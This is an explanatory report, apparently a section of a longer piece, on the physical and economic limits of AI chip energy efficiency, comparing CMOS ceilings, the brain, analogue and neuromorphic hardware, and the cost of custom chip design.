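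At the geometric midpoint of every range, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from the ranges and got a lower typical value, 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because in most combinations either the transistors or the wires use much more energy than their midpoint value, and that energy makes up most of the total. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so a plausible range is 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule.

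Ho and colleagues leave out leakage. At the low level they assume for modern transistors, 80 billion of them would leak only 0.01 watts. Ignoring leakage is the weakest step in their derivation, because it may not be justified at the lowest voltages. To stay fast at 0.1 volts, a chip needs transistors that turn on at a lower voltage, and each 0.06-volt reduction in that turn-on voltage raises leakage at least tenfold. Lowering it by 0.3 volts would raise leakage 100,000-fold, and the same 80 billion transistors would then leak about 160 watts. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can ignore leakage only if the voltage stays high enough. Chips near the top of the efficiency range they estimate would therefore probably have to be slow or use a different kind of transistor.

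### How much room today's chips have left

Ho and colleagues used the H100 as their baseline, at 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. They assumed that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so the 16-bit ceiling is a sixteenth of the 4-bit ceiling, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. They give a 50% chance that progress stops before that point.

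The table compares the same ceiling with newer chips and with NVIDIA's low-voltage test chip, which had no off-chip memory.

| Chip | Number format | Operations per joule | Ceiling | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 207 times |
| H100 (2022) | 8-bit | 2.9 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 410 times |
| Rubin (2026) | 8-bit | 9.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120 times |
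| Rubin (2026) | 4-bit | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 240 times |
| NVIDIA's test chip at 0.46 volts | 4-bit | 9.6 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 49 times |

For 8-bit numbers, four years of development cut the remaining room for efficiency gains from 410-fold to 120-fold. Rubin has more room left on 4-bit numbers because halving the length of a number only doubles the chip's speed but raises the efficiency ceiling fourfold. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that GPU efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a further 120-fold gain would take about 19 years.

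The ceiling excludes off-chip memory, since the wire lengths cover only the arithmetic unit. At the ceiling, a 4-bit operation uses 0.0002 picojoules. Fetching one 4-bit weight from an H100's memory takes 47 picojoules, over 200,000 times as much. With better wires, moving four bits the 3 centimetres from the memory chips would take 0.024 picojoules at the most optimistic wire and voltage values in the table of inputs, or 0.45 at mid-range values, which is still 110 to 2,100 times the energy of the operation. The ceiling is therefore a guide to large matrix multiplications, in which the chip uses each weight thousands of times, but a poor guide to a model that serves one user.

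### The ceiling and the brain

A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts does 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The CMOS ceiling is 94 times that for 4-bit numbers and 24 times that for 8-bit numbers, which Carlsmith thinks are precise enough for synapses. If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of his range, its efficiency is about equal to the 4-bit ceiling. If it does 10¹³, the 4-bit ceiling is 9,400 times the brain's efficiency. So across nearly all of Carlsmith's range, conventional chips could in principle do arithmetic more efficiently than a brain.

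Suppose a chip runs a single mind that shares its weights with no other, and it moves each 4-bit weight 3 centimetres to use it for only one multiplication and addition. With the wires just described, it would need between 0.012 and 0.23 picojoules per operation. That is 0.6 to 11 times the brain's 0.02 picojoules, which already include reading the synapse. Even at the limits of the technology, such a chip might only match the brain unless its memory is placed closer to its arithmetic circuits.

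### Cannell's case that little room is left

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that brains and GPUs are already within a factor of 10 to 100 of the practical limits. He starts from the claim that a fast, reliable bit takes about 1 eV. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long (roughly the wavelength of an electron), and each using up to 1 eV to pass the bit to the next. This comes to about 100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per bit for every millimetre of wire, or 10 with a lower voltage and elaborate error correction. Real wires on chips typically use between 10 and 100 femtojoules, so Cannell concludes that they can hardly improve.

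Cannell applied the same figures to the brain. If its wiring carries about 10 bits per second, signalling takes at least a watt or so. Synapses need energy too, because their analogue signals require many charged particles to stand out from the noise. He estimates that a multiplication with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles, and that all the brain's synapses need 0.1 to 1 watt. He puts the brain's total power at 10 watts, so by his estimates it could be roughly ten times more efficient.

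He calculated that a 2021 GPU moved a few hundred electrons per switch, when one would be enough in theory. This suggests a possible efficiency gain of about 100-fold, or about 10-fold if each transistor also has to charge ten short pieces of wire. He also cites an estimate by Ralph Cavin and colleagues that, once transistors can shrink no further, a GPU would have 100 times as many of them as one from 2021 but be only about three times as energy-efficient. Rubin is already 3.4 times as efficient as the H100 of 2022 on 8-bit numbers. Some of that gain comes from better design, which an estimate based on transistors alone leaves out.

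Cannell mainly wanted to know how fast AI could improve once it matched the brain. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the physical limit, hardware could still improve a million-fold after that point. He thought this would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace, and much less if AI did the engineering. If the brain is close to the limit, an AI that matches it has already made most of the possible gains, so further improvement should be slower.

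The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows, because neurons must pump thousands of ions across their membranes to send an impulse. Cannell disputed this figure in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). He also rejected Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI rewrites its own code, becomes far more capable than people and kills them all within days.

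Yudkowsky's and Cannell's figures conflict less than they appear to, because Yudkowsky's compares the brain with the Landauer limit and Cannell's compares it with the best conventional computer. At kT ln 2 per bit, 20 watts is enough to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Dividing that by Yudkowsky's factor of half a million gives 1.4 × 10¹⁶, or 14 bits for each of the 10¹⁵ operations in Carlsmith's central estimate, so his factor is about right for the gap to the Landauer limit. The gap to the best conventional computer is much smaller, because even a chip at the CMOS ceiling would use some 18,000 times as much energy as the Landauer limit requires for erasing four bits.

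### The prize contest of 2023

In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked readers to check Cannell's physics in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, which drew more than 100 comments. He reports in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) that four critics won $150 each, partly funded by Cannell: Ege Erdil (also one of Ho's co-authors), Steven Byrnes, and two people writing as spxtr and DaemonicSigil. Gietelink Oldenziel describes himself as a layman and judged whether the arguments were new and substantial, so the prizes don't settle who was right. He had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but by the end of the contest he thought the tile model "seems likely invalid".

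#### A cable that beats the minimum

Erdil suggested testing the supposed minimum on a real cable, and spxtr did the sum for 100 metres of a thick coaxial cable. With 1 watt going in at 5 gigahertz, about a tenth of the power comes out at the far end and the rest turns into heat. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most data a noisy channel can carry:

capacity = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

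If thermal noise were the only noise, this cable could carry 160 billion bits per second. Dividing the lost power by this rate and by the cable's length gives about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 1/200 of Cannell's lower figure of 10. A hundred times as much noise would raise this figure only to about 0.07.

Cannell replied that he had never meant a limit for every kind of wire, and regretted using the word "fundamental". He agreed that signals that travel as waves can use far less energy, but said they need much thicker wires than a chip has room for. This is a fair defence of his conclusion about chips, but he also concedes that the minimum comes from the size and design of the wires and doesn't follow from thermodynamics alone.

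#### Why a wire is not a row of bits

Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, objects to dividing the wire into tiles. He imagines a chip raising the voltage at one end of a 0.1 mm wire over 0.1 nanoseconds. A signal crosses the wire in a small fraction of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire at once. Landauer's minimum for copying a bit applies when two neighbouring bits could have differed and afterwards must agree. The parts of the wire never differ, so the wire holds one bit, and sending it erases nothing along the way.

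Byrnes says chips lose so much energy in their wires because they use the same voltage to switch transistors and to send signals. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise in a wire. Since energy grows with the square of the voltage, wires use about half a million times as much energy as they need to. Avoiding this waste would take a tiny voltage converter at every transistor, or a new kind of switch. Byrnes considers this very hard but not impossible, and doesn't expect it soon.

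Byrnes's method also explains why Cannell's numbers fit real chips. With a typical capacitance, a 500-millivolt signal takes about 11 femtojoules per millimetre, close to Cannell's lower figure. Byrnes calls the agreement a coincidence. Cannell finds that hard to believe, because nerve fibres, which evolved separately, use similar amounts of energy per bit and nanometre. But a nerve fibre also works by charging and discharging a capacitance at a voltage well above the noise, which can explain the similarity without Cannell's tile model.

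One commenter traced the tiles to papers by Cavin and Victor Zhirnov, who used them for an imaginary chip packed so tightly that its wires are as short as its switches. For long wires, Cavin and Zhirnov used the same capacitance formula as Byrnes.

#### What it costs to erase a bit reliably

DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes the 1 eV figure that Cannell's argument starts from. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a computer erasing the bit can recover most of that energy and give off little more than kT ln 2. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. DaemonicSigil also points out that multiplication can be done digitally instead of with the brain's analogue method. Cannell estimates that an 8-bit analogue multiplication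 takes about 6,000 eV, while the thermodynamic minimum for a digital one is less than 0.32 eV.

Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which throw away the whole energy of each bit. He accepted that he should say so every time. He still doubted that any irreversible method could reliably erase a bit using much less than 1 eV, and quoted Michael Frank, a leading researcher in reversible computing, in support.

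DaemonicSigil followed up with a simulation in *time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023). The simulated method lowers the barrier between the bit's two states, then slowly raises the energy of the unwanted state so that the particle representing the bit has time to leave it. Cannell objected that moving the barrier must itself use up bits. DaemonicSigil replied that the barrier moves exactly the same way each time, so moving it creates no information that must be erased.

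Frank later joined the discussion and explained that the passage Cannell quoted was about conventional chips. More complicated methods can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, but they generally take longer, and most analyses ignore the energy needed to control them. So DaemonicSigil is right about the laws of physics, and Cannell is right about the chips that companies make now. It is an open question how much of the gap between current chips and the physical limit engineers could close.

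### Improvement after AI reaches brain level

Cannell's conclusion about GPUs doesn't depend on his tiles, since Ho and colleagues used ordinary capacitance and still found a ceiling, at about 120 to 240 times Rubin's efficiency. This is somewhat higher than Cannell's factor of 10 to 100, but much lower than a million. His conclusion about the brain also roughly holds if the comparison is with conventional chips, since the ceiling is 24 to 94 times the brain's efficiency on Carlsmith's central estimate. The claims that fail are that thermodynamics sets a minimum energy per millimetre of wire, and that no computer could be much more efficient than a brain.

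So we can't count on better versions of today's chips to make AI a million times more energy-efficient. This limits rapid progress less than Cannell suggested. Commenters on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* pointed out that an AI could use more hardware, up to a brain the size of a factory. Cannell answered that chips take time to make, but their supply has grown a great deal since then. Better software could also bring gains on the same chips. Cannell thinks the brain's software is efficient too, but admits that his argument for this is softer and less quantitative.

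On Carlsmith's central estimate, chips at the 8-bit efficiency ceiling could do the arithmetic of about 130 billion brains on the power that the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030, compared with 1.1 billion for Rubin GPUs.

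## Could analogue or neuromorphic chips approach the brain's efficiency?

The ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated applies to digital chips that keep memory and arithmetic apart. Analogue in-memory chips meet neither condition. They store each weight as an electrical property of a tiny device and use currents to multiply in the same place. Neuromorphic chips also keep memory beside their computing units, but most of them are digital. To use a weight once, a recent analogue array needs about a hundredth of the energy that an H100 needs to fetch and use it. Larger systems that run language models have so far used about half as much energy as the GPUs best suited to the same task.

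### How an analogue array multiplies

An analogue array is a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. The device's conductance, meaning how easily current flows through it, represents a weight. The chip applies each input as a voltage to one row. By Ohm's law, the current through a device equals its conductance times the voltage. The currents from all the devices in a column flow into the same wire and add up, so the column carries

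I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

If the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts and the conductances are 10 and 30 microsiemens (millionths of an ampere per volt), the two currents are 2 and 3 microamperes, and the column carries their sum, 5 microamperes. All the columns work at the same time, so the array multiplies a grid of weights by a list of inputs in one step, without moving any weights.

Real arrays need some additions. A conductance can't be negative, so in *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) give each weight two columns and subtract one current from the other. They apply an 8-bit input as a series of pulses, one for each bit or group of bits, and earlier pulses contribute more to the result. At the end of each column, an analogue-to-digital converter produces the digital output by counting how many times the current fills a small capacitor.

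### What uses up the saving

Analogue-to-digital converters often use more energy than the multiplication. They account for up to 60 per cent of the energy used in recent analogue chips, according to *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025). Once noise limits precision, each extra bit quadruples a converter's energy use. At a 60 per cent share, one more bit would raise the whole chip's energy use to 2.8 times its original level, and one bit fewer would cut it by 45 per cent.

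A taller array shares each conversion among more multiplications, but each conversion also needs more energy. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) explains that if the products in a column are independent, four times as many rows double the typical sum and quadruple the largest possible one. The typical sum then covers half as much of the converter's range, so measuring it equally well takes one more bit. That bit quadruples the conversion energy, so the energy per multiplication stays the same. Designers can recover some of the lost savings by letting the converter cut off the rare large sums.

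Noise also limits the multiplication itself. A current consists of separate charge carriers, and a count of N carriers fluctuates by about √N. A circuit therefore needs about 256², or 66,000, carriers to tell 256 levels apart, which is 8-bit precision. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* gives a similar figure of 100,000 for an 8-bit multiplication. The table compares this with a digital multiplier, whose energy use grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

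| Precision | Levels | Charge carriers an analogue circuit needs | Energy of a digital multiplication, relative to 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 bits | 16 | 256 | 4 |
| 6 bits | 64 | 4,100 | 9 |
| 8 bits | 256 | 66,000 | 16 |

Cannell's minimum for 8 bits is about 0.001 picojoules (pJ). A digital multiplication and addition at the CMOS ceiling would take 0.0017 pJ, so the two methods have similar limits at this precision. At 4 bits, the analogue limit would be roughly 100 times lower than the digital one. Analogue computing therefore makes most sense at low precision, such as the 4-bit numbers that AI has moved towards.

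A chip can also reach high precision by splitting each number over several wires, which engineers call "bit slicing". Two 4-bit signals need about 500 carriers, compared with 66,000 for a single 8-bit signal. In *Analog Versus Digital*, Sarpeshkar proposed on general grounds that the most efficient computer mixes analogue and digital methods and spreads its information over many wires of moderate precision, and that the brain probably does so too. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews bit slicing, error-correcting codes and other ways to raise precision, all of which add overhead. Two slices, for example, need twice as many devices and conversions as one.

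The devices are also imperfect, because programming brings each conductance only near its target, and the value can then drift. In phase-change memory, for example, a pulse of heat switches part of a material between a crystalline state that conducts well and a glassy one that conducts poorly. The glassy part keeps slowly rearranging, which changes the weight. In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) added a thin conducting film that suppresses such fluctuations, and reached almost 6 bits of precision.

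### A flash array with 25 million weights

Narayanan and colleagues at IBM and the memory maker Micron built their array from flash memory, the kind in memory cards. Flash is very dense because manufacturers stack its cells in many tiers. The team bonded a chip containing the converters and control circuits to the memory and tested 48 tiers, which hold 25 million weights. Each of the array's four sections performs 131,072 multiplications and additions every 360 nanoseconds.

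The team programmed an image-recognition network with 11 million weights into the array. On a test with 10 image categories, the network's accuracy fell from 96.4 per cent in software to 96.0 per cent on the array. With 100 categories, it fell from 79.8 to 76.6 per cent. The array's errors were about as large as those of a digital circuit with weights of 3 to 4 bits.

The array reached 4.2 trillion operations per joule. This figure covers only the matrix multiplications, since ordinary software did the rest of the network's work. The team measured no GPU for comparison. At this efficiency, a multiplication and addition together take 0.48 pJ, including reading the weight. An H100 uses 47 pJ to fetch a 4-bit weight from its memory, about 100 times as much. Batching removes most of that energy use, and Rubin at peak speed performs 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per joule as the array, so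 the array's advantage is limited to small batches.

In-memory computing can also be fully digital, as on d-Matrix's Corsair card. Narayanan and colleagues list four earlier analogue chips, which perform 5 to 21 trillion operations per joule, and a digital one from 2026, which performs 63 trillion. The digital chip also uses full 8-bit weights, but it holds only 131,072 of them, and its figure excludes the energy needed to load new ones. *IMC-CLINIC* cites an analogue chip that performs 128 trillion operations per joule and compares it with a digital circuit that performs 5 trillion, but the digital circuit dates from 2018. Most of the saving seems to come from keeping the weights in place, which doesn't require analogue arithmetic.

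Results for a single array are also better than results for a working system. IBM's analogue speech-recognition chip did 20 trillion operations per joule in one array. When five such chips ran a model with 45 million weights, the best chip reached 12.4 trillion, according to *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips*. *Hardware implementation of memristor-based artificial neural networks* advises caution with figures from prototypes that leave much of their electronics off the chip. Simulations have given even more favourable results. *Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy* (2017) calculated that an analogue array would need about 170 to 220 times less energy than digital designs for one matrix multiplication.

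### What makes a chip neuromorphic

According to Olin-Ammentorp's figures, a typical neuron has 6,000 synapses and receives 4,200 impulses per second, but sends only one every 1.4 seconds. Neuromorphic chips imitate this pattern. Each core keeps its own weights in a small memory beside its arithmetic circuits and sends a message only when its output is not zero.

Intel's Loihi 2 does all of this with ordinary digital CMOS circuits, so the CMOS ceiling applies to each of its operations. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* that digital neuromorphic chips save energy by doing fewer operations and moving less data, and that the savings depend on the task.

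Neuromorphic chips have only a small lead over GPUs in energy efficiency per operation. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists Loihi 2 at 15 trillion operations per joule, about 1.5 times Rubin's 8-bit figure. SpiNNaker2, a German and British design, performs 6.4 trillion, which is less than Rubin. The paper lists the H100 at 5.65 trillion, but that assumes half of the weights are zero. Without this assumption, the figure is 2.8 trillion.

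Memory capacity is a bigger obstacle to running a whole brain. The largest Loihi 2 system has 1,152 chips, which together have room for 1 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A human brain has 86 times as many neurons and at least 780 times as many synapses.

### A language model on Loihi 2

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a language model with 370 million weights on Intel's chip. They chose a design whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 times a common factor, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. About 35 per cent of the weights are zero, and the chip skips them. Instead of using attention, the model keeps a fixed-size running summary, so its energy per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

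With a single user, the system used 0.405 joules per token generated. The team compared it with two transformers of 400 and 500 million weights running on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a 15-watt GPU for robots and other small devices. These used 0.72 and 0.79 joules per token at best, and about 1.2 joules with 16,000 tokens of text. The system therefore used about half as much energy as the transformers for most text lengths, and about a third as much for the longest.

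Part of this saving comes from the model. The transformers used 16-bit weights, while Loihi 2 stored its weights in 8 bits. 8-bit versions of the transformers would have had less data to fetch, which might have closed much of the gap. The larger transformer also averaged 51 per cent on six language tests, compared with 40 per cent for the model on Loihi 2.

The same model used about 10 joules per token on an H100, 24 times as much as on Loihi 2. Reading the model's weights from the H100's memory should take only 0.07 joules, so nearly all of that energy went into powering a large GPU while it was idle. When the H100 instead read a 16,000-token prompt, it could process many tokens at once and used 0.0009 joules per token, about a quarter of Loihi 2's 0.0037.

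The energy figure for Loihi 2 covers 24 chips, each running one layer of the model. It leaves out the first and last steps, which turn tokens into numbers and back and would take another seven chips. Only one chip works at a time when the model generates text, and the other 23 still draw power while idle. From tests on a single chip, the team had estimated 0.059 joules per token for the whole model. The measured figure was seven times higher, though the team expects to reduce it with further optimisation.

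### NorthPole with one user and with many

IBM's NorthPole is modelled less closely on the brain. It is a digital chip with 256 cores and 192 megabytes of memory spread among them, and it never fetches weights from off-chip memory while it runs. In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) ran a code-writing model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards. The cards drew 672 watts and produced 28,356 tokens per second for 28 users, or 0.024 joules per token.

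An H100 serving one user took 73 times as much energy per token as IBM's NorthPole. NVIDIA's L4, a smaller GPU, took only 2.2 times as much when serving 64 users. The 73-fold gap is again mostly due to the GPU having nothing to batch. IBM also assumed that the H100 drew its full rated power of 700 watts, but GPUs draw only 50 to 60 per cent of their rating while generating tokens, according to Golden and colleagues. Correcting for this alone would lower the ratio to about 40. NorthPole also calculated with 4-bit inputs, while the GPUs used 16-bit ones.

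A year later, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, measured a complete system. It ran a model with 8 billion weights on 84 cards in six servers. With 28 users, it drew 10 kilowatts and generated 10,341 tokens per second, so each token took about 1 joule. The model was almost three times as large as the earlier one, but each token took 40 times as much energy. One reason is that the servers themselves draw 3.7 kilowatts when idle. The cards were also less busy. Each request moves through 81 stages in turn, so with 28 requests, about two thirds of the stages must be waiting at any moment.

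DeBole and colleagues give no GPU baseline. By the estimate in the section on hard-wired chips, a busy H100 would use about 0.13 joules per token for a model of this size, or perhaps twice that with its server. NorthPole would use roughly four to seven times as much energy per token as a busy GPU, but it gives each user a token every 2.8 milliseconds. An H200 that serves one user at a somewhat lower speed uses 1.5 to 1.8 joules per token.

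| System | Task and model size | GPU baseline | Batch size | GPU's energy ÷ chip's energy | What the chip's figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash array, 2026 | Recognising images, 11 million weights | None | – | – | Matrix multiplications only |
| Loihi 2, 2025 | Writing text, 370 million | Jetson Orin Nano | 1 | 1.8 to 3 | Chips, without first and last steps |
| Loihi 2, 2025 | Writing text, 370 million | H100, same model | 1 | 24 | Chips, without first and last steps |
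| NorthPole, 2024 | Writing code, 3 billion | H100 | NorthPole 28, GPU 1 | 73 | Cards only |
| NorthPole, 2024 | Writing code, 3 billion | L4 | NorthPole 28, GPU 64 | 2.2 | Cards only |
| NorthPole, 2025 | Writing text, 8 billion | None | 28 | – | Whole system |

### Combining analogue arrays with sparse signals

The analogue and neuromorphic approaches save energy in different ways, so combining them might multiply the savings. With 4 bits per weight, Cannell's network of 10¹⁵ bits would draw 12 kilowatts for a hundred full passes per second at the flash array's 0.48 pJ per weight. Reading the weights from an H100's memory at the same rate would draw 1.2 megawatts. But 12 kilowatts is still 600 times the brain's power. If the chip used energy only for active weights, about one in 200 by Cannell's estimate, the power would fall to 60 watts, or three times the brain's.

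Analogue-to-digital converters limit how much energy an analogue array can save when few inputs are active. The array is efficient because one conversion covers the products from hundreds of rows. If one input in 200 is active, a column with 512 rows adds up just two or three products at a time, but the converter uses about as much energy as it would for hundreds. The chip can skip a conversion only when none of the rows is active.

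Neurons avoid this problem by adding up inputs in analogue form and sending an impulse only when the total crosses a threshold, so they don't have to measure the total at every step. BrainScaleS-2, a research chip from Heidelberg University, works in a similar way, with analogue neurons that exchange digital impulses. It does only 9 billion operations per joule, a thousandth of Rubin's figure, though its manufacturing process is many generations older.

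The flash version of this network would also be large, with chips covering 50 square metres at the present density. The flash cells alone would need only 2.5 square metres, so smaller converters and control circuits would greatly reduce the total area.

### Light, superconductors, reversible circuits and random devices

Light-based chips multiply by dimming or shifting beams of light and add up the results in a detector. In 2025 the company Lightmatter ran image-recognition and language models on such a processor. The results still have to be converted to digital numbers, and precise converters can easily use more energy than everything else, according to *Mirage* (2023), a design for a light-based training chip. *Mirage* avoids the need for precise converters by replacing each number with its remainders after division by several small numbers. For example, 23 leaves remainders of 2, 3 and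 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. A chip can multiply the remainders separately at low precision and then reconstruct the full result. Nobody has yet shown that a complete light-based system, including its lasers and memory, uses less energy than a current GPU on a large model.

Superconducting circuits use metals that lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero, so their switches need extremely little energy. Researchers at Yokohama National University have built a small 4-bit processor this way. However, the circuits must be kept cold, and at 4 kelvin even a perfect refrigerator needs (300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 joules to remove one joule of heat. Real refrigerators need several times more. The technology also lacks dense memory, which is more important for neural networks than fast switches.

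Reversible circuits avoid erasing bits and return the charge from each switch to the power supply. They must switch gradually to do this, so a chip needs more circuits to maintain its overall speed. The start-up Vaire Computing has made a test chip that recovers part of its energy. A useful processor would have to recover most of its energy, and its timing circuits would have to use less energy than this saves.

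Probabilistic hardware uses devices that flip randomly between 0 and 1, and a voltage controls the odds. It suits problems that require trying many combinations at random. *Intrinsic annealing in a hybrid memristor-magnetic tunnel junction Ising machine* describes a working prototype, but all its units take turns using a single random device. A larger machine would need one device per unit so that many units could change at once. *Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware* (2026) reports that a probabilistic model would run over 1,000 times as fast on an analogue in-memory processor as on GPUs and TPUs. That result is for speed, not energy use, and comes from a model of the processor. Today's language models are also not this type of probabilistic model.

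### Do further gains need new devices?

Katti and colleagues think analogue or neuromorphic chips could approach the brain's efficiency. They argue that progress in CMOS is flattening as chips approach a floor of about 100 femtojoules (0.1 pJ) per operation, and that further improvement will require new devices and materials. Ho and colleagues are among the sources they cite for this floor, but Ho and colleagues' efficiency ceiling implies 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation and 3.4 for a 16-bit one. The floor can't be 100 femtojoules, because Rubin already uses about 50 per 4-bit operation at peak speed.

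Mamaluy and colleagues make a better case. In their simulations, one modern transistor needs only 0.03 to 0.05 femtojoules to switch, but a digital multiplication and addition involve thousands of switches and take at least 100 femtojoules. A better transistor wouldn't reduce that total much. An analogue circuit could replace those switches with a few movements of charge, and the team sets a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation. The circuit would need transistors that respond smoothly to a signal, but manufacturers have spent decades perfecting ones that are either fully on or fully off. However, NVIDIA's digital test chip has already reached the target range, using 10 femtojoules per 4-bit operation at low voltage, though it is slow and has no off-chip memory.

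NVIDIA's Dally considers non-silicon computing not yet competitive, according to a summary of *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a talk he gave in Singapore. He says the speed of a single GPU rose 5,000-fold in 12 years. Better manufacturing contributed only a factor of 3, while shorter numbers contributed a factor of 32 and more complex instructions much of the rest. He expects formats with fewer than 4 bits and sees room for several more doublings, though he concedes that the easy steps are over. NVIDIA has an interest in this view, but the record supports his account of the past decade. His remark about non-silicon computing doesn't cover much of the competition, since flash arrays and Loihi 2 are made of silicon. Even shorter numbers would also benefit analogue circuits, whose energy use falls faster with each bit removed than that of digital circuits.

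Olin-Ammentorp doubts that reducing the energy used for multiplication is the right goal, because industry is already pursuing it and chips are about to match the brain in this respect. He thinks the brain is ahead because it has dense, low-energy memory where the computing happens, works efficiently without batching, and learns from each experience as it comes. He recommends research on these features and on avoiding conversions between analogue and digital signals.

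The brain's energy use supports his argument. Katti and colleagues report that the grey matter of the cortex uses about 3 watts, of which 1.67 go to communication, only 0.05 to computing, and about 1.3 to changing synapses. The cortex therefore uses about 25 times as much energy for learning as for computing, and a device that used no energy for multiplication would hardly reduce the total.

Most of the new hardware is weakest at learning. To change the weights in the flash array, the chip must erase a whole block and then program the devices one at a time, at voltages so high that it must first disconnect the logic circuits. Loihi 2 can learn on the chip, but most neuromorphic chips run models trained on GPUs. Katti and colleagues therefore expect neuromorphic chips to succeed first in sensors, drones and robots, where a fixed model must react quickly on little power. They think data centres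 are unlikely to install racks of them beside GPUs in the near future.

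## Does the wide use of AI pay for more efficient chips?

Designing a chip costs about the same whether a factory makes a thousand copies or a million, but every copy in use saves its owner money. Heavy use of AI therefore makes it worthwhile to design chips that do only one kind of work well. Lower electricity bills are a small part of the incentive. Companies gain much more by avoiding NVIDIA's profit margin and by getting more work out of sites with a limited power supply.

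### How many chips repay a design

A new design pays for itself once it has replaced more than N GPUs, where

N = F ÷ (H + E)

F is the cost of the design, H is the saving on hardware for each GPU replaced, and E is the saving on electricity over the life of that hardware.

Industry sources put F at roughly half a billion dollars for an advanced AI chip, Jayaprakash reported for Reuters in August 2026. The consultancy IBS estimates $725 million for a large chip made with 2-nanometre technology, including $314 million for software and $154 million for checking the design. Shilov, in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, objects that this assumes a company with no existing circuits or code to reuse. Philpot gives a range of $10 million to more than $100 million in *What Is an AI ASIC?*, a guide from the Bitcoin-mining industry. The first version of a chip rarely goes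 into mass production, according to Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) in *The EDA Primer*. Each new version needs another set of masks, the stencils that a factory prints circuits with, and a set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars.

Estimating H requires the price of a GPU. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts NVIDIA's margin on this GPU at about 80 per cent, which implies a price of $32,000. The owner of a custom chip pays the manufacturing cost plus the smaller margin of a design partner such as Broadcom, which works with Google and OpenAI. Broadcom expects to sell $350 billion of AI chips over two years for about 30 gigawatts of computing, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. In its latest quarter, 73 per cent of its AI revenue came from custom chips and most of the rest from networking. If that share holds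 and each chip, with its part of the system, draws 1,250 watts like Jalapeño, one chip costs about $10,600. Broadcom doesn't supply the memory, which adds $2,900 if it costs as much as the B200's. About 1.25 Jalapeños do the work of one GB300, so replacing a $32,000 GPU costs around $17,000, and H is the difference, $15,000. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, likewise says that Jalapeño runs leading models at half the cost of a GPU, though his company sells the chip.

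Jalapeño's measured efficiency lead of 1.5 to 1.7 times saves about 500 of a GB300's 1,400 watts. Adding 30 per cent for cooling brings the saving to 650 watts, or 28,500 kilowatt-hours over five years. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, E is $2,850, less than a fifth of H.

| Design cost | GPUs to replace, counting electricity only | GPUs to replace, counting hardware as well |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 35,000 | 5,600 |
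| $500 million | 175,000 | 28,000 |
| $725 million | 254,000 | 41,000 |
| $2 billion, for a programme with several versions | 702,000 | 112,000 |

The largest users of AI far exceed these numbers. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If each replaced one GPU, the savings from about three days of shipments would cover the cost of a half-billion-dollar design. Counting only electricity savings, it would take 20 days of shipments. OpenAI plans to install 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027, roughly a million chips. Under the same assumptions, they would save $12.5 billion on hardware and $2.4 billion on electricity over five years.

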